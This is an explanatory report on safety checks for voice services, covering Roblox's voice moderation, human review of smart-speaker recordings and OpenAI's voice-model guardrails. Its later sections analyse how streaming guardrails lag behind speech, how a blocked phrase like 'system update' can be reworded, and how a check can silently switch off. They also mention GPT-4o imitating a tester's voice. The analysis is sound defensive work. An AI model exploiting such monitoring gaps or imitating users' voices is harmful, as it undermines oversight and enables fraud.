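People who talk a lot are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. An hour of continuous speech contains 240 segments, so at a 1 percent false-flag rate an innocent speaker would collect two or three false flags. A fair system has to ignore old flags or require a higher score before it acts. Roblox wrote that it started with "conservative thresholds", which reduce false flags but miss more violations. Its technical posts don't give the number of flags that leads to a suspension or the period over which Roblox counts them.

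Appeals correct some mistakes but are a poor way to count them. Few people are likely to appeal a warning that disappears from the screen on its own. In the last quarter of 2023, Roblox received 106,000 appeals over voice chat and granted 4,387, or 4 percent, but human moderators had made most of the original decisions. Across all types of content in the EU in 2025, Roblox fully reversed about 12 percent of appealed decisions. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* cites independent experts who told Facebook in 2019 that reversal rates should not be the only public measure of accuracy. Roblox does publish recall and precision for its public models.

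Its technical posts give no retention period for flagged audio, so it is unclear what a reviewer can listen to when someone appeals.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

When Roblox first tested voice warnings, it found that many people had broken the rules because they didn't know them. A warning could plausibly help these people, and Roblox has reported several improvements:

- After the initial rollout, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3 percent and violations per minute of speech by 11.4 percent.
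- After the January 2024 expansion, voice abuse reports per daily user fell by 53 percent.
- Among American users, abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50 percent after the first version's release.

Roblox doesn't describe a control group for any of these results. The 53 percent figure would also exaggerate the improvement if a smaller share of users talked, but the figure per hour of speech avoids this problem. Both figures still depend on people's willingness to report. Someone who sees software issuing warnings may decide there's no need to file a report, even if the abuse continues.

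If Roblox's own classifier counted the violations per minute, new slang could have lowered that figure, as with Activision's results from ToxMod.

False flags can also make warnings look more effective than they are. In the example above, about nine in ten of the wrongly warned speakers would have no second flag, so a company could count them as having stopped after one warning even though they had done nothing wrong. The same error may affect a Modulate case study of Among Us 3D, a game that replaced immediate bans with warnings and then mutes in October 2025. Comparing the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after, Modulate reports that 66 percent of penalised players stopped after a single warning.

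Roblox's trials in text chat suggest a smaller effect. In what Roblox calls experiments, notifications and time-outs led to 5 percent fewer messages blocked by its filter and 6 percent fewer penalties from abuse reports.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter that provides better evidence that a prompt can reduce offensive posts. However, Twitter users saw the prompt while they were still writing and could revise the tweet before anyone read it, whereas a Roblox speaker gets the warning after other people have heard the remark.

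#### The suspension experiments

Roblox has stronger evidence on suspensions. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly ran two randomised experiments on the platform over 26 days in the summer of 2024 for their paper *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (2025). Leavitt and Daly worked for Roblox, and Gleason was affiliated with both Roblox and Northeastern University.

One experiment covered 511,304 users with a first violation in a month. Half received a one-hour suspension and half a one-day suspension. The other covered 262,745 users with a second violation in a month, who received a suspension of either one day or three. Because Roblox assigned the lengths at random, any later difference between the groups should come from the length of the suspension.

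Of the users suspended for an hour, 27 percent broke the rules again before the experiment ended. A one-day suspension reduced that rate by 6.7 percent, to about 25 percent. Among the repeat offenders, 47 percent of those suspended for a day offended again, and a three-day suspension reduced that rate by 8.1 percent, to about 43 percent. The longer suspensions had little effect on how much people used Roblox.

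The one-day suspension reduced reoffending most among first-time offenders, by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent among people with five or more past violations. This supports giving first-time offenders a chance to learn, although it doesn't show that a milder penalty would work as well.

Some people evidently got round their suspensions. While the one-day group was still suspended and the one-hour group was free to return, reoffending was only 33 percent lower in the one-day group than in the one-hour group. It would have been 100 percent lower if nobody in the one-day group had been able to play. Gleason and colleagues conclude that users probably switched to other accounts, a possibility the study had allowed for by grouping accounts that appeared to belong to the same person.

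The benefit also shrank with time. In the first experiment, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 5.7 percent after two weeks and 3.1 percent after three. These figures count everyone who had reoffended since the suspension began, so the smaller reduction at three weeks suggests that the longer suspension partly postponed offences instead of preventing them.

The experiments covered many kinds of user-reported violations. They compared suspensions of different lengths and included no group that received only a warning. They show that a longer penalty works somewhat better than a shorter one, but they can't confirm that automatic voice warnings halved abuse. A similar experiment could test this by randomly withholding the first warning from some speakers and having people label a sample of both groups' later speech.

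### Differences between languages

Version 3's recall varies widely between languages. The table gives some of the highest and lowest results, along with English and Spanish.

| Language | Recall | Precision in Roblox's test |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Thai | 69.6% | 92.7% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Turkish | 32.9% | 60.8% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% |
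| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% |

Roblox chose a separate threshold for each language to keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent. An innocent Arabic speaker should therefore be no more likely to be flagged than an innocent English speaker, but abuse in Arabic is much more likely to be missed than abuse in English.

Precision appears higher in Arabic than in English only because violations made up a larger share of the Arabic test set. If 1 segment in 200 were a violation in both languages, precision would be about 13 percent in Arabic and 25 percent in English.

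Roblox has turned off chat in parts of the Middle East. It removed voice and text chat in Saudi Arabia in autumn 2025 after the government identified serious violations and raised the possibility of blocking the platform, according to Arab News' *Roblox efforts made no difference to inappropriate content for children* (2025). In The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026), a Roblox executive said the company wanted time to improve its Arabic safety technology. It was especially interested in models built for Arabic from the start. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says “chat will remain off”* adds that these models would need to understand the language's dialects.

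*Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported on November 22, 2026, that chat was still off in the United Arab Emirates. Weak voice detection can't be the whole reason, because version 3 catches slightly less in Czech than in Arabic. Government pressure and text chat probably mattered too. Roblox's stated benchmark is its English technology for personal information, which detects 98 percent of attempts to share it.

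### Age checks before anyone speaks

Roblox also limits who can talk to whom. Since January 2026, users everywhere have had to pass a facial age check before they can chat. In a letter to Ofcom, Roblox set out the resulting rules, which for voice chat inside games work as follows:

| Age | Strangers the user can talk to |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | None, because voice chat is unavailable |
| 13–15 | Users aged 13 to 17 |
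| 16–17 | Users aged 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over, if the other person's age band allows it |

A 30-year-old stranger therefore can't talk to a 14-year-old, regardless of how the classifier would have scored the conversation, though a 24-year-old can still talk to a 16-year-old. Users can talk across these age limits with "trusted" contacts. Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) says the company enabled this for users aged 13 and over in February.

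The age estimates for users under 18 are off by an average of 1.4 years, so some 12-year-olds will get voice chat and some 13-year-olds won't. People can also borrow an account from an older or younger sibling. Roblox looks for playing habits that don't match the recorded age and may then ask for another age check.

In June 2026, Roblox introduced separate account types for younger users worldwide (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). Two months later, Australia's online safety regulator found that adults could still contact children on the platform (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*).

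Niche Gamer's *UK looks to ban children from using voice chat in games* (2026) reported in June that the British government was considering going further, by banning children from using voice chat with strangers. A ban would stop many harmless conversations between teenagers. But Roblox can't count on software to catch an adult who speaks to a child romantically or sexually, because the classifier that Liu and colleagues tested did worst on dating and sexting.

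## Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant: people listening to recordings

Amazon, Apple and Google had people listening to voice recordings before Roblox opened voice chat. Their job was to find out when a voice assistant had misheard someone, not to look for abuse. Many customers learned of this only in 2019, when reporters described the practice at each company.

A voice assistant is supposed to send sound to its maker only after someone presses a button or says a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". Sometimes the device mistakes another sound for the wake word, which Google calls a "false accept", and records people who don't know it is listening.

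### What the reviewers heard

Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (April 2019) described a team of contractors and employees, in places from Boston to Romania, who listened to as many as 1,000 clips per nine-hour shift. *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that there were thousands of these workers. They transcribed requests to play a song or turn off the lights, and Amazon used the results to improve Alexa.

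That July, a Google subcontractor's employee showed the Belgian broadcaster VRT how reviewers did the same work for Google Assistant. They corrected software-generated transcripts, adding every cough, and noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, its reporters heard more than 1,000 clips, including 153 in which nobody had given the command. Some of these were bedroom conversations, family rows and business calls.

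The 153 clips make up about 15 percent of what the reporters heard, but accidental recordings were probably rarer across the whole service. Google sent reviewers commands that its software had found difficult, and the software would often have trouble with a conversation not meant for the assistant.

Later that month, a contractor told The Guardian that Siri's reviewers regularly heard medical discussions, drug deals and people having sex (MacRumors, *Contractors Working on Siri 'Regularly' Hear Recordings of Drug Deals*, 2019). Another former contractor described hearing more than 1,000 recordings a shift, each a few seconds long and most of them ordinary commands (IAPP, *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*). Both accounts could be accurate, because even if only one recording in 200 was private, a reviewer who heard 1,000 a shift would hear five private ones.

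### How anonymous the speakers were

Amazon's reviewers saw a customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number with each recording, but not the customer's full name, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to “improve the customer experience”* (2019). Google replaced the user's name with a serial number. Apple used a random identifier and said it did not link requests to a customer's Apple ID, but the contractor who spoke to The Guardian said the recordings still came with location, contact details and app data.

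Detaching a speaker's name from a recording does little to hide their identity if they say it aloud. VRT NWS traced several people from addresses they had mentioned and played them their own recordings. Google's reviewers also had to look up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly, so they could identify a speaker in the course of their work.

### What they were told to do about abuse

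The Alexa team sometimes heard distressing things, including a child screaming for help. Amazon said it had procedures for such cases. But two workers in Romania had asked for guidance and been told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere, according to Truthdig's *Is Your Smart Speaker Listening In on You?*

One of VRT's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman in obvious distress. Google's reviewers had specific instructions for passwords and account numbers, but no clear ones for a person in danger. Google replied in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that it told reviewers to transcribe only speech directed at Google, not background conversations. Apple encouraged its contractors to report accidental activations as a technical problem, but gave them no instructions for reporting what they heard.

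These rules made sense for measuring speech recognition but were bad for noticing abuse. People rarely direct threats at their smart speaker, so the recordings most likely to contain violence were accidental ones, which reviewers were supposed to treat as faults or background noise.

Companies have good reasons not to call the police about every alarming clip. A few seconds of screaming could come from a television, and a company would have to undo its own anonymity measures to find the household. But a contractor working to a quota is the wrong person to make that judgment. The companies could have let reviewers pass such clips to a small trained team.

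### How much people can hear

A spoken AI service that handled 10 million ten-minute conversations a day would produce about 1.67 million hours of speech daily, counting both the user and the AI. If each clip lasted four seconds, a reviewer working at the fastest pace reported at Amazon, 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, would hear only about 67 minutes of speech a day. Transcribing and labelling would take up the rest of the shift.

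The table compares this with reviewers who do nothing but listen, without a pause, for eight hours.

| Share of speech reviewed | Hours of speech a day | Reviewers who transcribe | Reviewers who only listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.67 million | 1.5 million | 208,000 |
| 0.2% | 3,333 | 3,000 | 417 |
| 0.01% | 167 | 150 | 21 |

Google said its reviewers heard about 0.2 percent of audio clips, and Apple later put the figure for Siri at less than 0.2 percent. Reviewers may work more slowly than the Amazon rate suggests. One Google contractor transcribed about 1,000 clips a week, according to Fox News, which is a fifth of the Amazon rate if both worked five days.

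Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains something harmful, which comes to 1,000 a day. A random sample of 0.2 percent would include about two of them each day. Over a month, the reviewers would find about 60, enough to estimate roughly how common the problem is, but they would not hear the other 29,940.

Software can make reviewers more likely to hear a problem by choosing their clips, as ToxMod does for Activision's moderators. However, reviewers who hear only flagged clips can't discover what the software misses. For example, Google said in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that the Assistant deleted audio as soon as it detected a false accept, or accidental activation. It evidently failed to detect the ones in the 153 clips, and a human listener had to notice them.

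Reviewing even 0.2 percent of recordings intrudes on a lot of people. Someone who speaks to an assistant ten times a day makes 3,650 requests a year, so reviewers who listen to a random 0.2 percent will hear about seven of that person's clips. At that rate, reviewers miss 499 of every 500 problems but will almost certainly hear any given regular user at some point.

### The strain of listening

The evidence on how this work affected reviewers is mostly anecdotal. Truthdig reported that Alexa workers shared upsetting recordings in an internal chat room partly to relieve stress. The Siri contractor described being uncomfortable hearing such private material, and went public partly for fear that someone would misuse it. These accounts don't show how many reviewers suffered lasting harm.

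The experience of Facebook's moderators is stronger evidence that reviewing disturbing material can be harmful. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. They reviewed social media posts, so the case can't show whether sound alone is easier or harder to bear. Someone transcribing a scream has to keep listening, perhaps several times, and can't glance away as they could from a picture or skim as they could with text.

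The people who reviewed voice assistant recordings heard mostly harmless clips. If a company sends its reviewers only clips that software has flagged as abusive, each hour of their work becomes more useful but probably more upsetting.

### Pauses, consent and deletion

Apple and Google stopped human review worldwide in the summer of 2019 and apologised. Amazon continued its programme, but in August it added a setting that let customers exclude their recordings.

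Apple announced in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that it would no longer keep audio by default. It would ask users to opt in before anyone listened to their requests, let only its own employees listen, and try to delete accidental recordings. Google said it would review existing users' audio only if they reconfirmed the setting. It also promised to delete most stored audio after a few months and to let users make their devices less sensitive to the wake word.

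Because most people never change a default, Amazon's opt-out system lets reviewers hear nearly everyone, while Apple's and Google's opt-in systems limit them to volunteers. Volunteers' accents and habits may not match those of other users, so the company may miss errors that affect people who didn't volunteer.

Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts by default. A transcript can be as revealing as a recording, but is less useful for finding errors. If Siri transcribes "call Anna" as "call Hannah", the transcript looks sensible, and nobody can check it once the audio is gone. Clubhouse's deletion rule, by contrast, preserved a room's audio if somebody complained in time.

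A consent setting cannot cover everyone a smart speaker might record. The person who sets up the speaker can agree to human review, but it may also record a child, a guest or a neighbour who was never asked.

### Penalties and settlements

Court and government documents confirm the amounts in three American cases.

| | Amazon | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $25 million civil penalty | $95 million settlement | $68 million settlement |
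| Court order | July 19, 2023 | September 4, 2025, amended September 22 | October 13, 2026 |
| Subject | Keeping and deleting recordings, especially children's | Accidental Siri recordings | Accidental recordings and sharing with outside reviewers |
| Period | From at least May 2018 | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |

#### Children's recordings on Alexa

Sources give two dates for the Amazon case. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced the case on May 31, 2023, according to the privacy group EPIC (2023). Schuster (2023) reported a later announcement, made seven weeks afterward on the day the court entered the order.

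The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened. When parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it erased the audio but kept the transcripts, according to the FTC. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. For at least a year, Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to users' recordings, though many had no business need for them.

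Under the terms set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must honour requests to delete voice data, tell customers how it keeps and deletes that data, and remove child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent objects. The lesson for designers is that a deletion button has to delete the transcript and every other copy as well as the sound file.

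#### Accidental recordings

Apple's settlement covers American owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, after an unintended activation. The amount is in the amended approval order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported the first approval, which is why some accounts give an earlier date.

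Google signed its settlement agreement in January 2026 and denied any wrongdoing. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* said that the court had not decided who was right. It described payments but no changes to how Google records or reviews speech.

About 1.49 million people filed claims, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56, while people claiming only for a privacy violation can expect $2 to $10. Although the privacy violation caused the scandal, the buyers had the stronger case, because in 2022 the court refused to let people sue as a group over accidental recordings or human review and allowed only the buyers' claims to go ahead.

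A separate lawsuit against Amazon shows the legal importance of disclosure. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes people who registered an Alexa device from people who only lived with one. According to Grande's *Amazon Shakes Bulk Of Alexa Users' Secret Recordings Suit* (2026), the judge found that Amazon had clearly disclosed that devices might activate accidentally, and that only some of the unregistered users had adequate wiretapping claims of their own. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2026) shows that in May 2026 Amazon was still opposing an attempt to revive the group's consumer protection claim.

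### What voice products keep

The big companies' rules on recordings had diverged by 2025. In January, Apple said it still kept no Siri audio unless the user had opted in. In March, Amazon withdrew a setting on some Echo speakers that had let people keep their recordings off its servers, though customers could still tell Amazon not to save recordings after processing them.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it stored audio from ChatGPT's voice mode alongside the transcript for as long as the conversation stayed in the user's history. If the user deleted the conversation, OpenAI would delete the audio within 30 days, unless it needed to keep it for security or legal reasons. Google warned users of Gemini, its newer assistant, that human reviewers saw some conversations. Google could keep the reviewed conversations for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the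 originals.

Companies revise such terms often, so any of these may have changed during 2026. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, a user who wanted to complain about something ChatGPT had said weeks earlier would still have had the recording, unlike most people on Clubhouse. But if the user had understandably deleted the upsetting conversation that evening, the recording, which was the only evidence, would have been scheduled for deletion.

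## OpenAI's first speech-to-speech models: checking transcripts while the model speaks

The people who reviewed Alexa and Siri recordings heard them after the conversations had ended. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a speech-to-speech model, GPT-4o, in 2024, it used software to check conversations as they happened. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to answer speech, so no human reviewer could have approved a reply before the user heard it.

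OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published in August 2024, describes two kinds of check. A text filter ran over transcripts of the user's words and the model's, and an audio classifier stopped the model if it began speaking in the wrong voice. ChatGPT has since moved to newer voice models, but OpenAI still offers developers transcript checks much like the text filter.

### The text filter

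OpenAI reused its text moderation model for speech by transcribing both sides of the conversation. It blocked the answer if the moderation model found something in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI thought erotic and violent content could be more harmful aloud than in writing, so for those categories the user's prompt alone was enough to block the answer.

OpenAI described this stricter rule in two ways. In one passage, the filter blocks the answer if the prompt contains "erotic or violent language". In another, the prompt has to request such content. Someone who describes being assaulted and asks what to do next uses violent language without requesting any, so the filter might block the answer under the first version but allow it under the second.

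The filter backed up the model's training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI ran its existing text tests as both text and speech to find out whether refusals learned from text carried over. The PDF and web versions of the card have the same date but give different results.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were safe, PDF version | 95% | 93% |
| Answers that were safe, web version | 99% | 100% |
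| Harmless requests not refused, PDF version | 81% | 82% |
| Harmless requests not refused, web version | 89% | 91% |

In both versions, switching from text to speech changed the results by no more than two points, so the refusals carried over. But the unsafe share of spoken answers to the test prompts is 7 percent in one version and rounds to zero in the web version, which implies very different workloads for the filter.

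OpenAI didn't report the filter's recall on speech or its detection latency, so the card doesn't show how much of a blocked answer users heard before it stopped.

### When the model used the wrong voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person it was talking to. In a recording that OpenAI published with the web version, the model bursts out with "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. According to heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, OpenAI gave no reason for the imitation, but the technology site Ars Technica suspected that background noise was the cause.

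A text filter can't detect voice imitation, because the words may be harmless. OpenAI worried that such imitation could make fraud easier, so it trained GPT-4o to use only a few preset voices, created with voice actors. It also added a classifier that checked whether the output matched the chosen voice as the model spoke. If it didn't, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

This was an easier task than recognising bullying on Roblox, because OpenAI knew exactly what permitted speech should sound like. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 both in English and in other languages, and a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

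The perfect recall is impressive, but OpenAI didn't publish how many samples it tested. If it tested 300 imitations and caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. The test also counted only "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice and included easy cases in which the model used another of OpenAI's voices.

The precision figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how common imitations were in the test. If 10 percent of the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 in English would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.46 percent. In real use, imitations were rare. If 10 of 100,000 English conversations contained one, the classifier would catch all 10 but also cut off about 460 harmless conversations.

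At a precision of 0.95, the same calculation gives about 585 harmless conversations cut off in other languages. One point less precision therefore means about a quarter more mistakes, although rounding makes this comparison rough. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary and said it was working on the problem. It had found the gap between languages from recordings made by more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them.

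A false alarm was also worse for the user in ChatGPT than on Roblox, where the first penalty is a warning that the speaker can ignore. The ChatGPT user lost the conversation, even though they had done nothing that a warning could have corrected.

### Tests with synthetic speech

OpenAI had many written safety tests but few recorded by people, so it used its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, to read the written prompts aloud. It then played the audio to GPT-4o and scored the text of the answers. This quickly produced a large set of spoken tests, but they only partly resembled real conversations.

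OpenAI left out or rewrote prompts that don't work as speech, giving the example of a university algebra question full of symbols. A more serious problem is that synthetic speech is clean. OpenAI said the tests might not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

OpenAI did test a range of accents, using 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries, and found no overall difference in how safely the model behaved. However, the same card reports "anecdotal evidence" that the safeguards weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking, deliberately or not. OpenAI gave no measurements of either effect.

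These are ordinary conditions for a phone call from a busy street. The scores in the table above come from clean recordings, so they probably overstate how well the model refused harmful requests in everyday use.

The test also scored only the text of the answers, so an answer could pass even if the model delivered it in a menacing tone or added sound effects. By July 2026, when it released the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI was testing with recordings from real users as well as synthetic speech, and warned that good results on synthetic prompts "may not translate to production behavior".

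### Checking an answer as it grows

Companies that build voice agents on OpenAI's models can choose their own checks. OpenAI provides a software toolkit for writing output guardrails, which check the agent's answers. A guardrail could simply search for a banned word, or it could use a second model to judge the text. The toolkit runs the guardrail on the transcript at intervals as the answer grows, and interrupts the agent if the answer fails the check.

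The default interval between checks is 100 characters. OpenAI gives this figure in its guides to the JavaScript and Python versions of the toolkit, and the JavaScript code uses it too. OpenAI explains in the Python guide that checking every word would slow the system down.

Suppose an airline's voice agent isn't allowed to promise refunds, but ten seconds into an answer it promises one. The promise falls in the second batch of 100 characters, which covers roughly the seventh to the fourteenth second of speech. Assume playback starts immediately and each check takes one second. The table shows how the result depends on generation speed.

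| Speed of generation | Second batch is ready | Check finishes | Promise plays at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as playback | 14.0 seconds | 15.0 seconds | Heard 5 seconds before the check finishes |
| 1.5 times playback | 9.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | Heard just before the check finishes |
| 2 times playback | 7.0 seconds | 8.0 seconds | Stopped with 2 seconds to spare |
| 4 times playback | 3.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | Stopped with 5.5 seconds to spare |

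In this example, the model has to generate speech at about 1.6 times playback speed for the check to finish in time. OpenAI's developer reference, *Realtime*, says only that the server produces audio "faster than realtime". A developer would have to measure how much faster, ideally on days when the server is slow as well as when it is fast.

Developers can change the interval between checks. One of OpenAI's code samples sets it to 500 characters, or about 35 seconds of speech. If the model generates speech at twice playback speed, the first check would then finish after 18.5 seconds, long after the promise. An interval of 25 characters would protect users better, but a one-minute answer would need about 34 checks instead of eight. If each check calls another model, the extra checks raise the cost.

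#### Stopping the sound

A check that finishes in time can still fail to protect the user. On some connections, OpenAI's server holds the unplayed audio and can clear it. OpenAI explains that on a WebSocket connection, the audio has already reached the developer's application, which must stop playback and discard the rest itself. If the developer forgets this step, the customer will still hear the refund promise even when the guardrail catches it.

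When a guardrail interrupts an answer, the toolkit sends the model the reason so that it can correct itself. The developer can supply an explanation, but otherwise the model receives only the guardrail's name. A name like "Rule 7" gives the model little information about what to correct.

The toolkit also keeps little evidence by default. It doesn't store audio in its local history unless the developer turns that on, and an interrupted answer has no final transcript. The developer's application receives a notice that identifies the answer, but no moderator sees the notice unless the company has arranged for that. A company that wants to know how many interruptions were justified therefore has to save the text that triggered each one.

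### The user's transcript arrives late

Checking the user's words is harder. Transcription starts only when the user's turn ends, so the model may start answering before the check can begin. OpenAI's Python guide lists only output guardrails for live voice agents, so developers who want to check the user's words have to build that separately.

The transcript can also be wrong even when the speaking model has understood the user. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives the example of a caller to an insurance company. The transcription model wrote "I had otoo accident", while the speaking model understood that the caller had been in an auto accident. If the transcription model garbled a threat in the same way, a text filter would probably miss it.

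OpenAI suggests asking the speaking model itself for a transcript, in a separate request that the user never hears. This should reduce mismatches, because the same model produces both the answer and the transcript and can use the earlier conversation to work out names. In OpenAI's examples, this method cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription when the model received only the latest remark, and 16 to 22 times as much when it received the whole conversation.

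The remedy doesn't make the transcript arrive before the answer, since the request also starts only when the user has finished speaking. It may also introduce a new weakness, because a model that follows instructions could obey one spoken by the user, such as "leave this sentence out", which an ordinary transcriber would write down.

### Making the answer wait

Developers can avoid the race by delaying the answer until the user's transcript has passed. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes how to do this with a gateway, software that sits between a company's application and the AI provider. LiteLLM's gateway works as follows:

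1. When a conversation starts, the gateway turns off automatic answers.
2. It passes the user's audio to OpenAI unchanged, and OpenAI transcribes it.
3. The gateway checks the finished transcript.
4. If the transcript passes, the gateway tells the model to answer. If not, it has the model speak a warning.

Checking the transcript before the model responds delays every answer, including the harmless ones. Suppose transcription takes 0.6 seconds, the check takes 0.2, and the model then responds in 0.32, GPT-4o's average. The user waits 1.12 seconds instead of 0.32. Over 20 answers, that adds 16 seconds of silence.

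If the same check ran alongside the answer, the model would start speaking after 0.32 seconds and the check could stop it after 0.8, so the user would hear about half a second of speech, or roughly one word. Even if transcription took three seconds, the user would hear only about seven words. In most conversations, letting the user hear a word or two of a bad answer seems better than delaying every turn. Waiting makes more sense if transcription is slow or if the first few words could do real damage.

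LiteLLM's method also protects less than it appears to. It checks the request but not the answer, so it would miss an agent that promised a refund in response to an innocent question. Its sample settings block the phrase "system update" as a possible attempt to manipulate the model. This would block a customer who said their phone broke after a system update, and an attacker could get around it by using different words. The sample warning names the phrase that triggered it, which would help an attacker reword the request.

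Words that LiteLLM blocks may still influence a speech-to-speech model's next answer. OpenAI adds the user's audio to the conversation as soon as the turn ends, and LiteLLM's description of a block does not mention deleting it. LiteLLM's claim that the model never processes a blocked instruction is therefore doubtful for this kind of model.

If a company selects a guardrail provider that doesn't support live voice, the gateway records an error and starts without the guardrail. Conversations then work normally, so the company may not notice that nothing is checking them. When LiteLLM described this feature, only its own content filter supported live voice.

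### Letting speech continue while actions wait

Many voice agents can also take actions, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. A bad answer does little harm if it is cut off after the first word, but a refund takes effect all at once. A delay for checking that would be annoying in conversation is therefore easier to justify before an action.

*Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, OpenAI's current advice for its newer model that listens and speaks at the same time, recommends that most applications run checks during the conversation but hold back sensitive actions until the checks pass. If a check fails or takes too long, the action stays blocked. LiteLLM's gateway does the opposite when it starts without a guardrail.

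A voice agent could refuse a request aloud while its software carries it out anyway. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of a caller who tries to change someone else's appointment. The application itself has to block the change, then instruct the agent to explain why. OpenAI therefore tells developers to test both the appointment record and the spoken reply.

Some companies may still need to check every word before a customer hears it, for example if an agent gives out medication doses. One of their two main options is to hold the audio in a queue and release it only after its transcript passes. In the airline example, at four times playback speed, the first batch would be ready after 1.75 seconds and checked after 2.75, so the customer would wait 2.75 seconds for the first word.

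Holding back the audio would add only one pause per answer, as long as generation stays well ahead of playback. The second batch would pass its check at 4.5 seconds but wouldn't be due to play until 9.75, after the first had finished. The application would also have to leave a margin around the approved words, because the transcript and audio don't line up precisely.

The other option is a cascaded voice system. OpenAI's *Voice agents* still recommends this design to developers who want to inspect the text at each stage. A company can check the whole answer, including any qualification at the end that changes the meaning of the beginning, before the agent speaks. The customer has to wait while the full answer is generated and checked, so this works better for short answers.

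## GPT-Live: safety checks on a model that listens and speaks at once

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began replacing the turn-taking model behind ChatGPT Voice with GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that keeps listening while it speaks. Paying users got GPT-Live-1, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

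This makes it harder to say what a safety check should examine, because software first has to work out where one message stops and the next starts.

### A separate path for sound

Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI gave audio its own path between the user's device and the voice model. Searching the web, using other software and saving the conversation happen separately, and the voice model doesn't wait for them, so a slow search delays only its own result.

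OpenAI doesn't specify where GPT-Live's safety checks run. A check that had to approve every sound before it played would be the kind of obstacle that OpenAI removed, so the checks probably run in parallel with the audio. If so, GPT-Live can't hold back a sentence until a check clears it, whereas a cascaded voice system can.

The voice model sends harder questions to a more capable text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this delegation. To save time, the server starts a session with the text model when the call begins and loads the conversation so far, before the user has asked anything difficult. The voice model can keep talking to the user while the text model works.

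Delegation makes the voice product much more knowledgeable. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 percent at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3 percent for its predecessor. A more knowledgeable assistant can give more useful help to someone planning harm. To prevent this, OpenAI relies partly on the text model's safety training and safeguards.

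Delegation could also make checking easier. The text model writes its answer before the voice model says any of it, so a guardrail could check the text first. The voice model may still reword the answer, and the new wording would need another check. When GPT-Live chats without delegating, there is no written answer to check beforehand.

### Rebuilding turns from continuous speech

Much of the software around GPT-Live is still built for conversations in which speakers take turns. Uberti and Malkani say this includes ChatGPT's on-screen conversation, some of its analytics and parts of its safety infrastructure. OpenAI's server therefore divides the continuous speech into messages from the user and the assistant.

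The server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who "has the floor", meaning whose turn it effectively is. It queues the messages and treats the newest as provisional, then finalises it once a speaker has held the floor long enough for the server to be confident about who was talking.

Suppose a user says, "I'm going to kill", hesitates, and adds, "the lights before bed". A safety check run on the first four words would flag a threat, and waiting for the rest of the sentence would avoid that mistake. Waiting would be the wrong choice, though, if the user had finished the sentence with a person's name.

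Uberti and Malkani write that every way of dividing up the speech "trades freshness for certainty". If the server commits to a message too early, the history becomes fragmented and its order unstable, but waiting too long delays the transcript and every feature that depends on it.

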